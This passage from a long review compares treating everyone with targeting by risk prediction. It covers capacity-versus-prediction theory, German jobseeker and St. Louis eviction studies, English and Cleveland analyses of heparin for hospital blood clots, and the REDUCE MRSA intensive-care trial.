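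On these assumptions, about 187 reluctant patients start exercising, and about 112 of them benefit. About 83 willing patients give up after an unfavourable prediction, and the prediction is wrong for about 33 of them. A few others give up despite a favourable prediction, so 40 patients in total miss a treatment that would have helped them.

Baumbach and colleagues give 3 points for each patient who gains pain relief because of the model and subtract 3 for each who loses it. Smaller effects, such as wasted time, side effects and stronger or weaker placebo responses, count for 1 point each. The total is 832 points, and because it is positive, they conclude that the model is worth offering at the population level.

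There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. The weights are guesses, and much of the total may come from the placebo points. About 362 patients would have exercised anyway and continue after a favourable prediction, so a stronger placebo response in each of them would add about 362 points. The model is also assumed to be right about who benefits in three fifths of cases, but that figure comes from its accuracy in predicting changes in pain, which cannot show who benefits from exercise.

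The score also compares the model with current care, in which half of the patients don't exercise, but a simpler way of encouraging them might work better. On the same assumptions, 55% of all patients would benefit from exercise, and the model adds about 73 to the number who actually benefit. Giving everyone a leaflet that states the average improvement of 14 points would match this if it persuaded 27% of the reluctant patients and discouraged nobody. Personalised information tends to change behaviour more than general information, but the leaflet would need to be only about half as persuasive as a favourable personal prediction.

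Baumbach and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are subjective and call their formula an illustration that is unrealistic to use in practice. They also suggest showing predictions only to patients who have already refused treatment, so that the predictions wouldn't discourage patients who are willing. Exercise has other health benefits, and the only side effect they list for it is muscle soreness, so recommending it to everyone looks better than using this model to decide who should do it.

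### When treating everyone does harm

Treat-all can also fail because people respond differently to treatment. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have a condition that makes a drug dangerous for them. Without the drug, 20 of these 100 people and 80 of the other 900 would have the outcome. The drug prevents 40 outcomes among the 900 but causes seven more among the 100. In a trial, the drug would prevent a net 33 outcomes per 1,000 people, about the same as in the original example. Treating only the 900 would prevent 40 outcomes.

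Treating people at high predicted risk first would make matters worse, because the people the drug harms would be among the first to get it. Their risk without the drug is 20%, compared with 9% for everyone else. The solution is to find and exclude people who respond badly, then decide whether to treat all the rest. The heparin comparisons do this by leaving out patients at high risk of bleeding.

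But apparent harm in a subgroup can be due to chance. Vickers and colleagues also built a model from just one of the colorectal cancer trials, which had 929 patients. Its predictions for individual patients ranged from a 10-point increase in risk with chemotherapy to a 30-point reduction. In the much larger pooled data, every subgroup was predicted to benefit, by 2 to 16 points. Doctors who relied on the smaller trial might have withheld chemotherapy from patients who would have benefited.

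Sometimes nobody can tell in advance whom a treatment will harm. If treatment prevents a net 33 outcomes per 1,000 people in a trial, it might have helped 33 people and harmed none, or helped 60 and harmed 27. Nobody can tell which from the trial's outcome rates, because no one is observed both with and without treatment. If the harm is the same outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, the average effect already includes it, and treat-all may still be the best available choice. If the harm is different, such as a fatal reaction to a drug that prevents a mild illness, it has to be added to the burden of treatment.

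## Choosing when there is not enough treatment for everyone

Treat-all is impossible when a vaccine is in short supply, or when a regulator has too few experts to evaluate every AI system. Capacity is the share of the population that a programme has the resources to treat. When capacity is below 100%, a programme can still avoid prediction by allocating treatment through a lottery.

### A weak ranking against a lottery

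Suppose there are only 50 places for the 1,000 people in the example. A lottery would reach about five of the 100 future cases. Giving the places to the 50 people with the highest scores would reach about 11, even with an AUC of only 0.64. At a burden of £10 per person, the lottery would gain £500 and choosing by score about £1,760, a difference of about £1,260. When there was enough treatment for everyone, choosing by the same score gained only £200 more than treat-all.

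The fiftieth person on the list has a risk of about 19%, far above the treatment threshold of 5%. Hundreds of people lower on the list would also benefit from treatment but can't have it. Places are given in order of predicted risk, so even if the predictions are all too high or all too low, the same people are treated as long as the order doesn't change.

A list for allocating scarce treatment needs to put the people who would benefit most at the top. Ordering the list by risk may not do this, and in the trials of financial aid reminders it did worse than choosing people at random would have.

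Choosing which groups to treat usually requires less data than accurately estimating every group's treatment effect. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, consider a planner who can treat only some of *M* groups, such as schools or age brackets. Estimating every group's effect to within an error of ε takes a trial with roughly *M*/ε² people. Choosing groups so that the total benefit is within a share ε of the best possible usually takes only about *M*/ε. For 20 groups and an ε of 5%, that is about 400 people instead of 8,000, ignoring constant factors. Groups far from the cut-off are easy to place on the correct side, and confusing two groups near it reduces the total benefit only slightly because their effects are similar.

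They checked this on data from five randomised trials by drawing small samples and comparing the resulting choices with those based on the full data. The choices from small samples were nearly as good, although the full-trial estimates used as the truth also contain errors. The method can fail when many groups are a moderate distance from the cut-off, where mistakes are common and serious. A planner also can't judge from a good ranking alone whether treatment is worth its burden, because that requires knowing the size of the effect.

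### More treatment or better prediction

Capacity is often limited by money, and money spent on prediction could buy more treatment instead. In the example, treating 113 people chosen by lottery reaches as many future cases as treating 50 chosen by score. If the £10 burden of treatment is entirely financial, the 63 extra places cost £630, so assessing all 1,000 people is worthwhile only if it costs less than 63p per person.

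The same comparison applies to improving a score. Raising the AUC from 0.64 to 0.75 would increase the number of future cases among the 50 people treated from 11 to 19. If the number of places is fixed, that improvement is worth about £1.60 per person assessed. But with 95 places, the programme could also reach 19 future cases using the old score, and the 45 extra places would cost only £450. If the programme can buy places, it should therefore pay no more than 45p per person assessed for the better score.

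Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studies this trade-off in general. Each person has known features *x* and would gain an amount *w* from treatment. The planner chooses a rule *a*(*x*), which is 1 for people who get treatment and 0 for everyone else, to

maximise E[*w* × *a*(*x*)], subject to E[*a*(*x*)] ≤ α,

where E is the average over the population and α is capacity. The best rule is to predict each person's benefit and treat the share α with the highest predictions, leaving out anyone whose predicted benefit is negative.

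Perdomo first assumes that benefits follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the known features explain a share γ² of the variance in benefit. For capacities below one half, the total benefit per member of the population is

αμ + γσφ(*z*).

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top share α of a bell curve begins, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at that point. The first term is the benefit from a lottery, and the second is the benefit that prediction adds. Any γ above zero therefore improves on a lottery, but the improvement is small if benefits vary little between people. With a capacity of 5% and a standard deviation of benefits one tenth of the mean, a lottery achieves 83% of the benefit of perfect prediction.

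The prediction-access ratio compares two ways of improving a programme:

prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in capacity / gain from a small improvement in prediction.

A ratio of 4 means that a step in capacity does four times as much good as a step in prediction. A small increase in capacity reaches people at the current cut-off, whose average benefit is μ + γσ*z*. A small increase in γ adds σφ(*z*) per unit. When capacity is low, φ(*z*) is roughly α*z*, so the ratio is approximately

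[γ + μ/(σ*z*)] / α.

Perdomo usually drops the μ term, leaving γ/α, on the grounds that benefits vary by much more than their average size. The ratio is large when α is small because better prediction only changes who gets the few existing places. Good targeting adds more benefit per place when places are scarce, but it applies to fewer places. Scarcity therefore need not make accurate targeting more important, though people often assume it does.

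### An example with 4% of the variance explained

Suppose a predictor explains 4% of the variance in benefit and a programme can treat 5% of people. Then γ is 0.2, and γ/α is 0.2/0.05, or 4. The comparison is between raising capacity from 5% to 6% and raising γ from 0.20 to 0.21, which increases the variance explained from 4% to only 4.4%.

Perdomo proves the formula only for capacities below 5%, and only to within a factor of four, so the table uses gains calculated directly. It shows the gain from treating 6% of people instead of 5%, divided by the gain from each of two improvements in prediction.

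| Improvement in prediction | Ratio if the average benefit is ignored | Ratio if the average benefit equals its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.20 to 0.21 | 3.1 | 12.8 |
| Variance explained from 4% to 5% | 1.3 | 5.4 |

Extra capacity does more good than better prediction in every case, but how much more depends on how a step in prediction is defined and on the average benefit. If benefits follow a bell curve with a mean of zero, treatment harms half the population. If 84% of people benefit, the mean equals the standard deviation and the right-hand column applies. γ/α may therefore understate the case for more capacity when a treatment helps most people.

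The next step is to include costs. A planner should expand capacity if

cost of the step in capacity < prediction-access ratio × cost of the step in prediction.

In a population of 1,000, one more percentage point of capacity means ten more treatments, which cost £100 at £10 each. With a ratio of 3.1, raising γ from 0.20 to 0.21 is the better investment only if it costs less than £32, or about 3p a person. If each treatment costs £1,000, the limit rises to about £3.20 a person. Improving prediction usually means collecting more information about everyone, such as through surveys or medical tests, and Perdomo counts the loss of privacy as a drawback.

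Some benefits are all-or-nothing, like avoiding a blood clot. In Perdomo's second model, which covers these benefits, the advantage of extra capacity is even greater when capacity is very low. Unless treatment costs several orders of magnitude more than prediction, the planner should expand capacity until it roughly equals the share of people who would benefit, and only then work on prediction.

### Limits of the prediction-access ratio

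Perdomo restricts these conclusions to treatments that are mostly beneficial. When a treatment such as an invasive examination harms many people, prediction has another use, because it can identify those who shouldn't have it. For the conclusions to apply, the planner must also know what extra capacity and better prediction would cost, and the prediction problem must be well specified. The planner in the model has enough data to learn how the treatment effect depends on the known features and predicts that effect, whereas most real programmes predict risk.

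The ratio also applies only to small changes from a programme's current position. A programme can use it to decide whether to spend the next pound on treatment, but not whether to keep expanding until it treats everyone. In the 1,000-person example, the people at the top of the list are the most likely to benefit, so each extra place is worth less than the one before. At a burden of £10, extra places stop being worthwhile after about 896 people, which is close to treat-all, and at £16 they stop after about 610. Perdomo notes that the best possible programme would predict perfectly and treat only those who benefit.

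### Finding the people who are worst off

Many public programmes try to find the people in greatest need rather than those who would benefit most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) considers an agency that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can screen a share α. The paper measures success by the proportion of the worst-off whom the agency screens, which is the sensitivity of its screening rule.

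In their theoretical model, outcomes and predictions both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. The share of variance explained, *R*², is ρ². The proportion of the worst-off found is

Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β.

The numerator is the probability that a randomly chosen person is both screened and among the worst-off. Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a cut-off on a bell curve, and Φ₂ gives the probability that two correlated quantities both fall below their cut-offs.

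The table applies this formula to an agency that wants to find the worst-off 15% and can screen 15% of people.

| Increase in variance explained | Additional share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 3.8 percentage points |
| 1% to 2% | 1.7 |
| 15% to 16% | 0.7 |
| 98% to 99% | 2.6 |
| 99% to 100% | 6.2 |

Improving prediction therefore helps most when it explains almost none or almost all of the variance in outcomes, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call a "first and last-mile effort". The first improvements help because the ranking depends on the correlation, which is the square root of the variance explained. Explaining 1% of the variance gives a correlation of 0.1, but doubling the correlation requires explaining 4%. When prediction explains 99% of the variance, the errors are still a tenth as large as the spread of outcomes, enough to put many people on the wrong side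 of the cut-off. The last improvements are especially useful only when the agency can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find.

The first-mile effect depends on measuring progress in variance explained. Measured in correlation, as in Perdomo's model, the first steps are not unusually valuable.

Between these extremes, expanding capacity usually helps more than improving prediction. When a predictor explains 15% of the variance, screening one more percent of the population finds another 1.6% of the worst-off, while explaining one more percent of the variance finds another 0.7%. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that a small increase in capacity does at least as much good as an equal increase in *R*² whenever *R*² is between 15% and 85%, the worst-off group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than that group.

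### German jobseekers

They then tested these ideas on German administrative records of 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. A machine-learning model trained on the earlier years predicted how long people who became unemployed in 2015 would stay unemployed. It explained 15% of the variance, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of periods lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

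| Share of jobseekers screened | Share of long-term unemployed found | Found per additional percentage point screened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 2.8 points |
| 25% | 56% | 1.9 points |
| About 40% | 75% | 1.3 points |

A lottery would find about the same share of the long-term unemployed as the share of jobseekers it screened, so the model does much better than chance at every level in the table. But finding three quarters of the long-term unemployed takes about 25 percentage points more screening capacity than would be enough with perfect predictions. The remaining quarter are spread among the 60% of jobseekers with the lowest predicted risk, so finding them all could mean screening everyone.

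The bell-curve model predicts detection rates of only about 23% and 47% for the first two rows, so it is a better guide to the general pattern than to the performance of a particular system.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared raising *R*² by ten percentage points with screening another 10% of jobseekers. They simulated the better predictions by shrinking all of the model's errors in the same proportion. If the agency started with no useful predictions and could already screen at least 10% of people, better prediction was more valuable. If it started with the actual model, extra capacity was more valuable over a wider range of initial screening capacities.

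They also tried a decision tree with only four levels of questions, simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper. Its detection rate was between 1% and 8% lower, depending on capacity. An agency could make up the difference by screening more people, which might cost less than running a complex model.

These results are about finding people, and the study did not test whether caseworkers' help shortened their unemployment. Its measure of success does not count false positives, so screening everyone always scores 100%. The measure is therefore useful for comparing ways to use a limited number of places, but not for deciding whether treat-all is worth its cost.

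*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, a follow-up by Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), examines which data are worth collecting. In another set of German records, data on people's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the benefit of prediction, and other data added little. If each type of data cost as much as five percentage points of capacity, the agency should obtain the most informative data first and then expand capacity. The right order also depends on the programme's aim. In a simulation of cash transfers in Ethiopia, giving more weight to the poorest households moved collecting data ahead of expanding capacity.

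### Choosing groups instead of individuals

A planner can also use the limited places to treat everyone in the groups with the greatest need, such as particular schools or neighbourhoods. This is treat-all on a smaller scale, and it requires only group averages. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, conclude that individual prediction does better than this approach only when inequality between groups is low and the budget is high.

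In the basic model, treatment improves welfare by the same amount for everyone except people who are already well off, who gain less. One planner pays for individual predictions and spends the rest of the budget on the people with the lowest predicted welfare. Another planner first treats the groups with the fewest well-off people, and pays nothing for that information.

Suppose the share of well-off people is spread evenly across groups, from (1 − *g*) to (1 + *g*) times its average, ρ̄. Let *B* be the budget and *C* the cost of treating everyone. Even if individual predictions are perfect, treating whole groups does at least as well when the predictions cost more than a share

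ρ̄ × [1 − *g*(1 − *B*/*C*)]

of the budget. The table shows this limit when half of the population is well off.

| Share of well-off people in each group | Budget, as a share of the cost of treating everyone | Cost of prediction at which groups do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 10% | 5% of the budget |
| 0% to 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% to 60% | 10% | 41% |
| 40% to 60% | 50% | 45% |

When groups differ greatly and the budget is small, the planner can spend it all on groups in which nearly everyone needs help, so individual predictions add little. When the groups are similar, half of the treatment goes to people who are already well off, and avoiding that waste justifies spending much more on prediction.

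Group-level allocation does even better if local administrators, such as head teachers, can leave out some of the best-off people. If the share they can reliably leave out is as large as the share of the whole population that is well off, group-level allocation works well however equal the groups are. If half of the population is well off and administrators can leave out only a quarter, the theorem's "high inequality" begins at 92% of the greatest possible inequality. Few real populations are that unequal, but less inequality is enough when predictions are expensive or the budget is small.

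Shirali and colleagues use "only if" in their paper's title to refer to a demanding standard, which requires individual prediction to do better under every distribution of need that fits a given level of inequality. Prediction may still do better in a particular city when that standard is not met.

*Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compared two ways of sending outreach workers to tenants at risk of eviction in St. Louis, in the United States. The workers could visit every property in the neighbourhoods with the most recent evictions, or only properties that a model flagged as high-risk. With enough resources to visit every property in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County, visiting the flagged properties instead would prevent an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 from visiting whole neighbourhoods. These figures assume that a visit reduces the risk of eviction by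 30%, which nobody tested, but their ratio would be the same for any other percentage.

St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States, yet high-risk properties were scattered across many neighbourhoods. Mashiat and colleagues also point out that the earlier model leaves out travel costs and lets local administrators skip people who don't need help. A door-to-door worker has no such administrator and spends most visits on people who are not at risk.

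The predictive signal was also much stronger in the County than in most of the medical examples. Over three months, 24.7% of flagged properties had an eviction filing, compared with 0.5% of the others. These rates imply that the model flagged about 11% of properties, including roughly six in seven of those with filings. In the City of St. Louis, the rates were 7.8% and 0.8%, and the model flagged fewer than half of the properties with filings. Visiting flagged properties there still prevented more evictions than visiting whole neighbourhoods.

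## A full comparison: preventing blood clots in hospital patients

Hospitals have enough heparin to give it to every medical patient who can safely take it. Two research groups have studied in detail whether hospitals should do so, and they disagree. In England, Davis and colleagues recommend treating all eligible patients. At the Cleveland Clinic, Mittman and colleagues would treat only patients above a risk threshold, set so that between a fifth and a third of patients exceed it. Both groups assume that heparin prevents about half of clots, and they nearly agree on the clot risk below which it does more harm than good.

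### The English model

Davis and colleagues simulated medical inpatients with an average age of 66. A decision tree covers the first six months, in which a patient may or may not receive heparin and may then have a clot, a major bleed, both or neither. The rest of the model follows survivors until death and includes the lasting damage clots can do, mainly post-thrombotic syndrome, which is long-term pain and swelling in a leg that has had a clot. The model calculates an average cost and an average number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for each strategy. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. The researchers valued a QALY at £20,000, the lower of the two figures generally used in England.

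Without heparin, 3.4% of the simulated patients have a clot with symptoms within 90 days. Another 30.5% have a silent clot, which nobody notices or treats. Heparin multiplies the risk of any clot by 0.49 and the risk of a major bleed by 1.53. A course of heparin costs £23.91. Scoring a patient takes five minutes of a doctor's time, which costs £9.08.

Davis and colleagues used the Padua score. *A comprehensive review of venous thromboembolism risk assessment models* (Alfehaid, Alsuhebany and colleagues, 2026) lists its items. Patients get three points each for cancer, a previous clot and three days of reduced mobility, two for recent surgery or injury, and one each for being 70 or over and for several other conditions. A 75-year-old with cancer therefore reaches the usual cut-off of four. Davis and colleagues took the score's accuracy from one study in a systematic review, *Risk assessment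 models for venous thromboembolism in hospitalised adult patients* (Pandor, Tonkins and colleagues, 2021). That study tested five scores on the same medical patients and found them about equally weak. At a cut-off of three points, Padua had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 73%.

| Who receives heparin | Share treated | Cost per patient | QALYs per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0% | £244.93 | 9.0033 |
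| Four points or more | 23% | £235.91 | 9.0243 |
| Three points or more | 35% | £231.70 | 9.0311 |
| Two points or more | 57% | £227.79 | 9.0417 |
| One point or more | 86% | £224.43 | 9.0544 |
| Everyone eligible | 100% | £216.49 | 9.0585 |

Treat-all produces the most health and costs the least. It is cheaper than treating no one because the clots it prevents would have cost more than the heparin. Compared with a cut-off of three points, it gives each patient an average of about ten more days of healthy life and saves £15 per patient.

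The figures in the table imply that about 2.6% of patients scoring below three points would have a clot with symptoms if untreated. Even among those with no points, the rate is about 2%. Not treating the patients with no points saves about £3 worth of heparin per patient assessed, but scoring patients costs £9 each.

Treating everyone also reduces the number of patients who suffer one of the worst outcomes (a fatal lung clot, a fatal bleed or a bleed in the brain) from 53 to 42 per 10,000, but other major bleeds rise from 53 to 79 per 10,000.

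To allow for uncertainty, Davis and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different plausible values for its inputs. Treat-all had a more than 99% probability of being the most cost-effective strategy. The score's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in every run, so this figure omits an important source of uncertainty. The researchers examined other values for sensitivity and specificity separately.

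### What reverses the English result

A much more sensitive score would probably be better than treating everyone. One study of medical and surgical patients found that a Padua cut-off of three had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 24%. With those figures, using the score had a 77% probability of being the best strategy. Hospitals would still treat 84% of patients, and using the score would be worth only about £12 more per patient than treat-all. By comparison, treat-all is worth more than £1,100 more per patient than treating no one. Davis and colleagues think the study probably overestimated the score's sensitivity.

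A large change in the risks would also reverse the result. Treat-all stops being best if the risk of a clot with symptoms falls from 3.4% to 0.6% and the risk of silent clots falls in proportion. It also stops being best if the risk of bleeding rises sixfold, or if the bleeding risk triples and the clot risk halves.

*Evaluation of venous thromboembolism risk assessment models for hospital inpatients* (Horner, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the full report of the same project, gives the best strategy for a range of risks. If bleeding stays at its usual level and the average clot risk is 1% or more, treating everyone is best. At 0.6% the best cut-off is two points, at 0.5% it is three, and at 0.3% it is four. At 0.25% nobody should have heparin.

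Treat-all remained best for medical patients under smaller changes: making the score free, quadrupling the cost of heparin, or doubling the harm from having injections.

The result is less certain for surgical patients, because heparin raises their rate of major bleeding from about 1.3% to 3.7%. Treat-all was still best in the main analysis, but with a probability of only 70%. Assuming either that the score was free or that the clot risk was half as high reversed the result.

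Using a score was better than treat-all for patients having a hip replaced, who need heparin for 28 days at a cost of £223. When Horner and colleagues substituted anticlotting tablets costing £63 and assumed they worked equally well, treat-all was again the best strategy.

### Two studies from the Cleveland Clinic

The Cleveland Clinic's own model, developed from the records of about 155,000 patients, estimates a patient's probability of having a clot within 14 days. In the first study, Mittman and colleagues applied the model to patients from the group's ten hospitals and compared several treatment thresholds. They assumed that heparin reduces clots by 46% and increases major bleeds by 65%, and they gave no heparin to the 13% of patients at high risk of bleeding.

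To compare thresholds, they calculated an incremental number needed to treat. This is the number of additional patients who must receive treatment to prevent one additional event when a hospital moves from one strategy to a more generous one:

incremental number needed to treat = increase in the share treated / decrease in the event rate.

If a hospital goes from treating 20% of its patients to treating 50%, and the rate of events (clots or major bleeds, counted equally) falls from 1.6% to 1.3%, it treats 30/0.3, or 100, additional patients for each event prevented. The last column of the table compares each threshold with the one above it.

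| Treatment threshold | Patients at or above it | Clots per 1,000 | Major bleeds per 1,000 | Incremental number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0% | 12.6 | 5.2 | – |
| 5.4% | 3% | 12.1 | 5.3 | 30 |
| 1.5% | 19% | 10.8 | 5.5 | 120 |
| 1.25% | 26% | 10.4 | 5.6 | 255 |
| 1.0% | 30% | 10.2 | 5.7 | 365 |
| 0.9% | 35% | 10.0 | 5.7 | 445 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1,035 |

The model's lowest predicted risk was 0.31%, so every patient is above the 0.3% threshold, which ignores cost. About 30% are at or above the 1% threshold, which accounts for cost. Each step down the table reduces the total number of events but requires more treatment per event prevented than the step before.

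The second study, *Estimated impact of model‐guided venous thromboembolism prophylaxis versus real‐world practice* (Mittman and Rothberg, 2026), compares what doctors at the same hospitals did with four rules for prescribing heparin. One rule combines the Padua score with IMPROVE, a score for bleeding risk. Two use the Cleveland Clinic's models of clots and bleeding. Of these, the "cautious" rule treats patients with a clot risk of at least 1% unless their bleeding risk is high. The "balanced" rule also treats patients at high risk of both clots and bleeding if a clot is more likely than a bleed. The fourth rule, near-universal treatment, gives heparin to everyone whose bleeding risk is low.

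| Strategy | Share treated | Clots per 1,000 | Major bleeds per 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padua and IMPROVE | 17% | 10.5 | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| Cleveland models, cautious | 22% | 9.9 | 5.5 | 15.4 |
| Cleveland models, balanced | 28% | 8.5 | 5.8 | 14.3 |
| Doctors' actual practice | 62% | 7.8 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| Near-universal | 87% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |

These figures assume that heparin prevents 52% of clots and increases bleeds by 37%. The balanced rule results in about as many events as actual practice with less than half the treatment. Doctors gave heparin to more than half of the patients at low risk of a clot and withheld it from more than a fifth of those at high risk. They paid almost no attention to bleeding risk.

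Near-universal treatment would lead to the fewest events in this group of 46,025 patients, 643 compared with 658 under the balanced rule, but about 27,000 more people would receive heparin. The incremental number needed to treat is 1,920. Mittman and Rothberg doubt that doctors would accept near-universal treatment. Only one of the more than 200 doctors they surveyed was willing to treat over 1,000 patients to prevent one clot.

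The figure of 1,920 understates the benefit of treating unflagged patients. The balanced rule gives heparin to the roughly 6% of patients at high risk of both a clot and a bleed, but near-universal treatment does not. Switching from the balanced rule to near-universal treatment therefore starts treating some patients and stops treating others, and the second change increases the number of events. The cautious rule is a fairer comparison because it also leaves out the 6%. Switching from the cautious rule to near-universal treatment means treating another 65% of patients and prevents 1.4 events per 1,000, or one for every 470 additional people treated. A hospital could also treat everyone at low risk of bleeding plus the 6%, which on these figures would reduce the total to about 12.9 events per 1,000, fewer than any strategy in the study.

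The results also depend on how well heparin works and how much bleeding it causes. At the least favourable values Mittman and Rothberg considered, heparin prevents only 27% of clots and increases bleeds by 92%. Near-universal treatment then leads to 17.3 events per 1,000 and the cautious rule to 17.0, so treating everyone at low risk of bleeding would be slightly worse than using the model.

### Why the answers differ

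Treat-all is better than a model when the risk among unflagged patients is above the treatment threshold. On health alone, the two groups' thresholds are almost the same. The Cleveland researchers use 0.3%, and in the English model, heparin does net harm only when the clot risk is below about 0.3% or 0.35%. The risk among unflagged patients differs much more. It is about 2.6% in the English model with a cut-off of three points, but averages just under 0.6% among eligible Cleveland patients below the 1% cut-off. The Cleveland average is above the health threshold but below the one that includes cost.

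| | English model | Cleveland studies |
|---|---|---|
| Clots counted | With symptoms and silent | Diagnosed clots only |
| Average clot risk without heparin | 3.4% with symptoms, over 90 days | 1.3%, over 14 days |
| Score | Padua | Cleveland Clinic model |
| Value of a QALY | £20,000 | $100,000, for the 1% threshold |
| Clots and bleeds | Weighted by their effects on health and cost | Weighted equally |
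| Main measure of success | Health gained for the money | Events prevented per patient treated |

Counting silent clots makes the benefit of heparin much larger in the English model. A rough calculation from its inputs suggests that about two thirds of the health gained by treating everyone comes from preventing post-thrombotic syndrome, and that silent clots cause about 95% of cases of the syndrome. The evidence for this is thin. In older trials, researchers scanned patients' legs and found 604 silent clots and 40 with symptoms. Horner and colleagues applied that ratio to the rate of leg clots with symptoms in an Italian hospital. They also assumed that a silent clot high in the leg is more likely to cause the syndrome than one with symptoms, because nobody treats it.

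But the result for medical patients doesn't depend on silent clots. When Horner and colleagues removed them from the model, treat-all was still the best strategy. When Davis and colleagues kept them but assumed they had no lasting effects, treat-all cost about £2,100 for each QALY gained compared with treating no one, far below £20,000. For surgical patients, using a score became the better choice with either change.

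The quality of the score probably matters more. Treating only the 35% of patients with at least three Padua points prevents about half as many clots as treat-all would. In the first Cleveland study, treating only the 25% of eligible patients with a predicted risk of at least 1% prevents nearly 60% as many.

Some of this advantage may not be real. Mittman and colleagues calculated the expected number of clots from their model's own predictions, so an error in those predictions would also affect the test of the strategy. Mittman and Rothberg report that the model is very well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, but another hospital would have to check this on its own patients. Padua may be better than it looks in the English analysis, because many patients in the validation study were already receiving heparin.

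The average risk also differs, but that alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Even if English patients had a clot risk of 1.3%, treating everyone would still be better than using a score as weak as Padua, according to Horner and colleagues' map. Treat-all might well be the worse strategy if the risk were that low, silent clots were harmless and the score were as good as the Cleveland model appears to be.

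The results on both sides depend on the length of follow-up. The English model assumes that about five days of heparin halves the risk of clots for 90 days, which overstates the benefit if the protection fades after patients go home. The Cleveland studies don't count clots after 14 days or bleeds after discharge, so they miss any later benefit or harm.

The Cleveland researchers also apply the 1% threshold to 14-day risks, although it comes from an earlier decision model that followed patients for three months. Half of the patients in the second study had a 14-day risk of at least 0.74%. If three-month risks were only 1.35 times as high as 14-day risks, half of the patients, rather than 30%, would be above the threshold.

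### Which disagreements are about facts

How often silent clots occur and what harm they do are factual questions that nobody has answered well. The accuracy of each score, the average risk in today's hospitals and how long heparin's protection lasts are also factual questions. *Identifying risk factors for venous thromboembolism in medical inpatients* questions whether the original heparin trials apply to current patients, because the trials enrolled only people with certain diagnoses, and hospital stays have since become much shorter. If heparin now prevents fewer clots than it did in those trials, both groups overestimate its benefit.

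The relative importance of a clot and a bleed is partly a question of fact. Mittman and colleagues weight them equally because, among patients treated for a clot, another clot and a major bleed are about equally likely to be fatal. But many clots and bleeds are not fatal, and patients may reasonably disagree about which they would rather risk.

The Cleveland researchers value a QALY at $100,000, about four times the English figure. That should make them more willing to give heparin, so a different value judgement about how much to pay for better health can't explain why they want to treat fewer people.

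The clearest disagreement about values is over efficiency. Mittman and colleagues object to universal treatment mainly because it takes so many extra courses of heparin to prevent each event. Davis and colleagues look for the strategy that produces the most health after allowing for its cost. Neither a number needed to treat nor a count of false positives can show whether treating everyone is worthwhile until someone puts a cost on each treatment.

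At the English price, 470 courses of heparin cost about £11,000, and 1,920 cost about £46,000. In the English model, one in nine clots with symptoms is fatal, and each death loses about nine QALYs on average. Preventing one such clot therefore gains roughly one QALY, worth £20,000, without counting lasting disability. The additional bleeds cancel some of this gain. Treating Cleveland's unflagged patients looks like a close call if it takes 470 courses to prevent one clot, and poor value if it takes 1,920.

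Assessing each patient's risk also takes up doctors' time. In four English hospitals that Horner and colleagues studied, about 80% of medical patients already received a preventive drug after an assessment with the health service's standard checklist. The researchers question whether a complicated form is worth completing when it recommends treatment for nearly everyone. They suggest making heparin the default and having doctors identify the patients who shouldn't receive it.

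Davis and colleagues suggest settling the remaining question with a trial that randomly assigns low-risk patients to heparin or no heparin. According to Horner and colleagues, removing all the uncertainty in the model's other inputs would be worth only 6p per patient if scores are as weak as Padua appears to be, because treat-all would almost certainly still be best. With a score as sensitive as the one in the mixed study, removing that uncertainty would be worth £2.42 per patient. Most of that value would come from learning how much heparin increases bleeding.

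## What trials and health policies show in medicine

Both research groups that disagree about heparin had to rely on simulations. For some other treatments, researchers have randomly assigned hospitals, clinics or patients to a treat-all or a targeted strategy and compared the outcomes. The largest of these trials concern bacteria in intensive care and malaria in pregnancy.

### Bacteria in intensive care

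Many people carry MRSA, a type of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists common antibiotics, in the nose or on the skin without being ill. It can cause serious infections in intensive care, so hospitals try to remove it, which is called decolonisation, using the same chlorhexidine washes and mupirocin ointment as the ABATE trial.

The REDUCE MRSA trial, published in 2013, compared three strategies in 74 adult intensive care units at 43 American hospitals. One group of hospitals screened patients for MRSA and isolated carriers. Another did the same and also decolonised the carriers. The third group stopped screening and decolonised all patients. The table gives patient numbers from *Patient Isolation Precautions* (Sprague, Reynolds and Brindley, 2016) and shows how each group's infection rates changed from before the trial.

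| Strategy | Patients | MRSA-positive cultures | Bloodstream infections of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and isolation | 23,480 | −8% | −1% |
| Screening and targeted decolonisation | 22,105 | −25% | −22% |
| Universal decolonisation | 26,024 | −37% | −44% |

Bloodstream infections fell to 56% of their earlier rate under universal decolonisation and to 78% under targeted decolonisation, so the rate relative to its earlier level was about 28% lower with the universal strategy. The hospitals that used the universal strategy had started with the highest infection rate, so part of their larger fall may have been regression to the mean.

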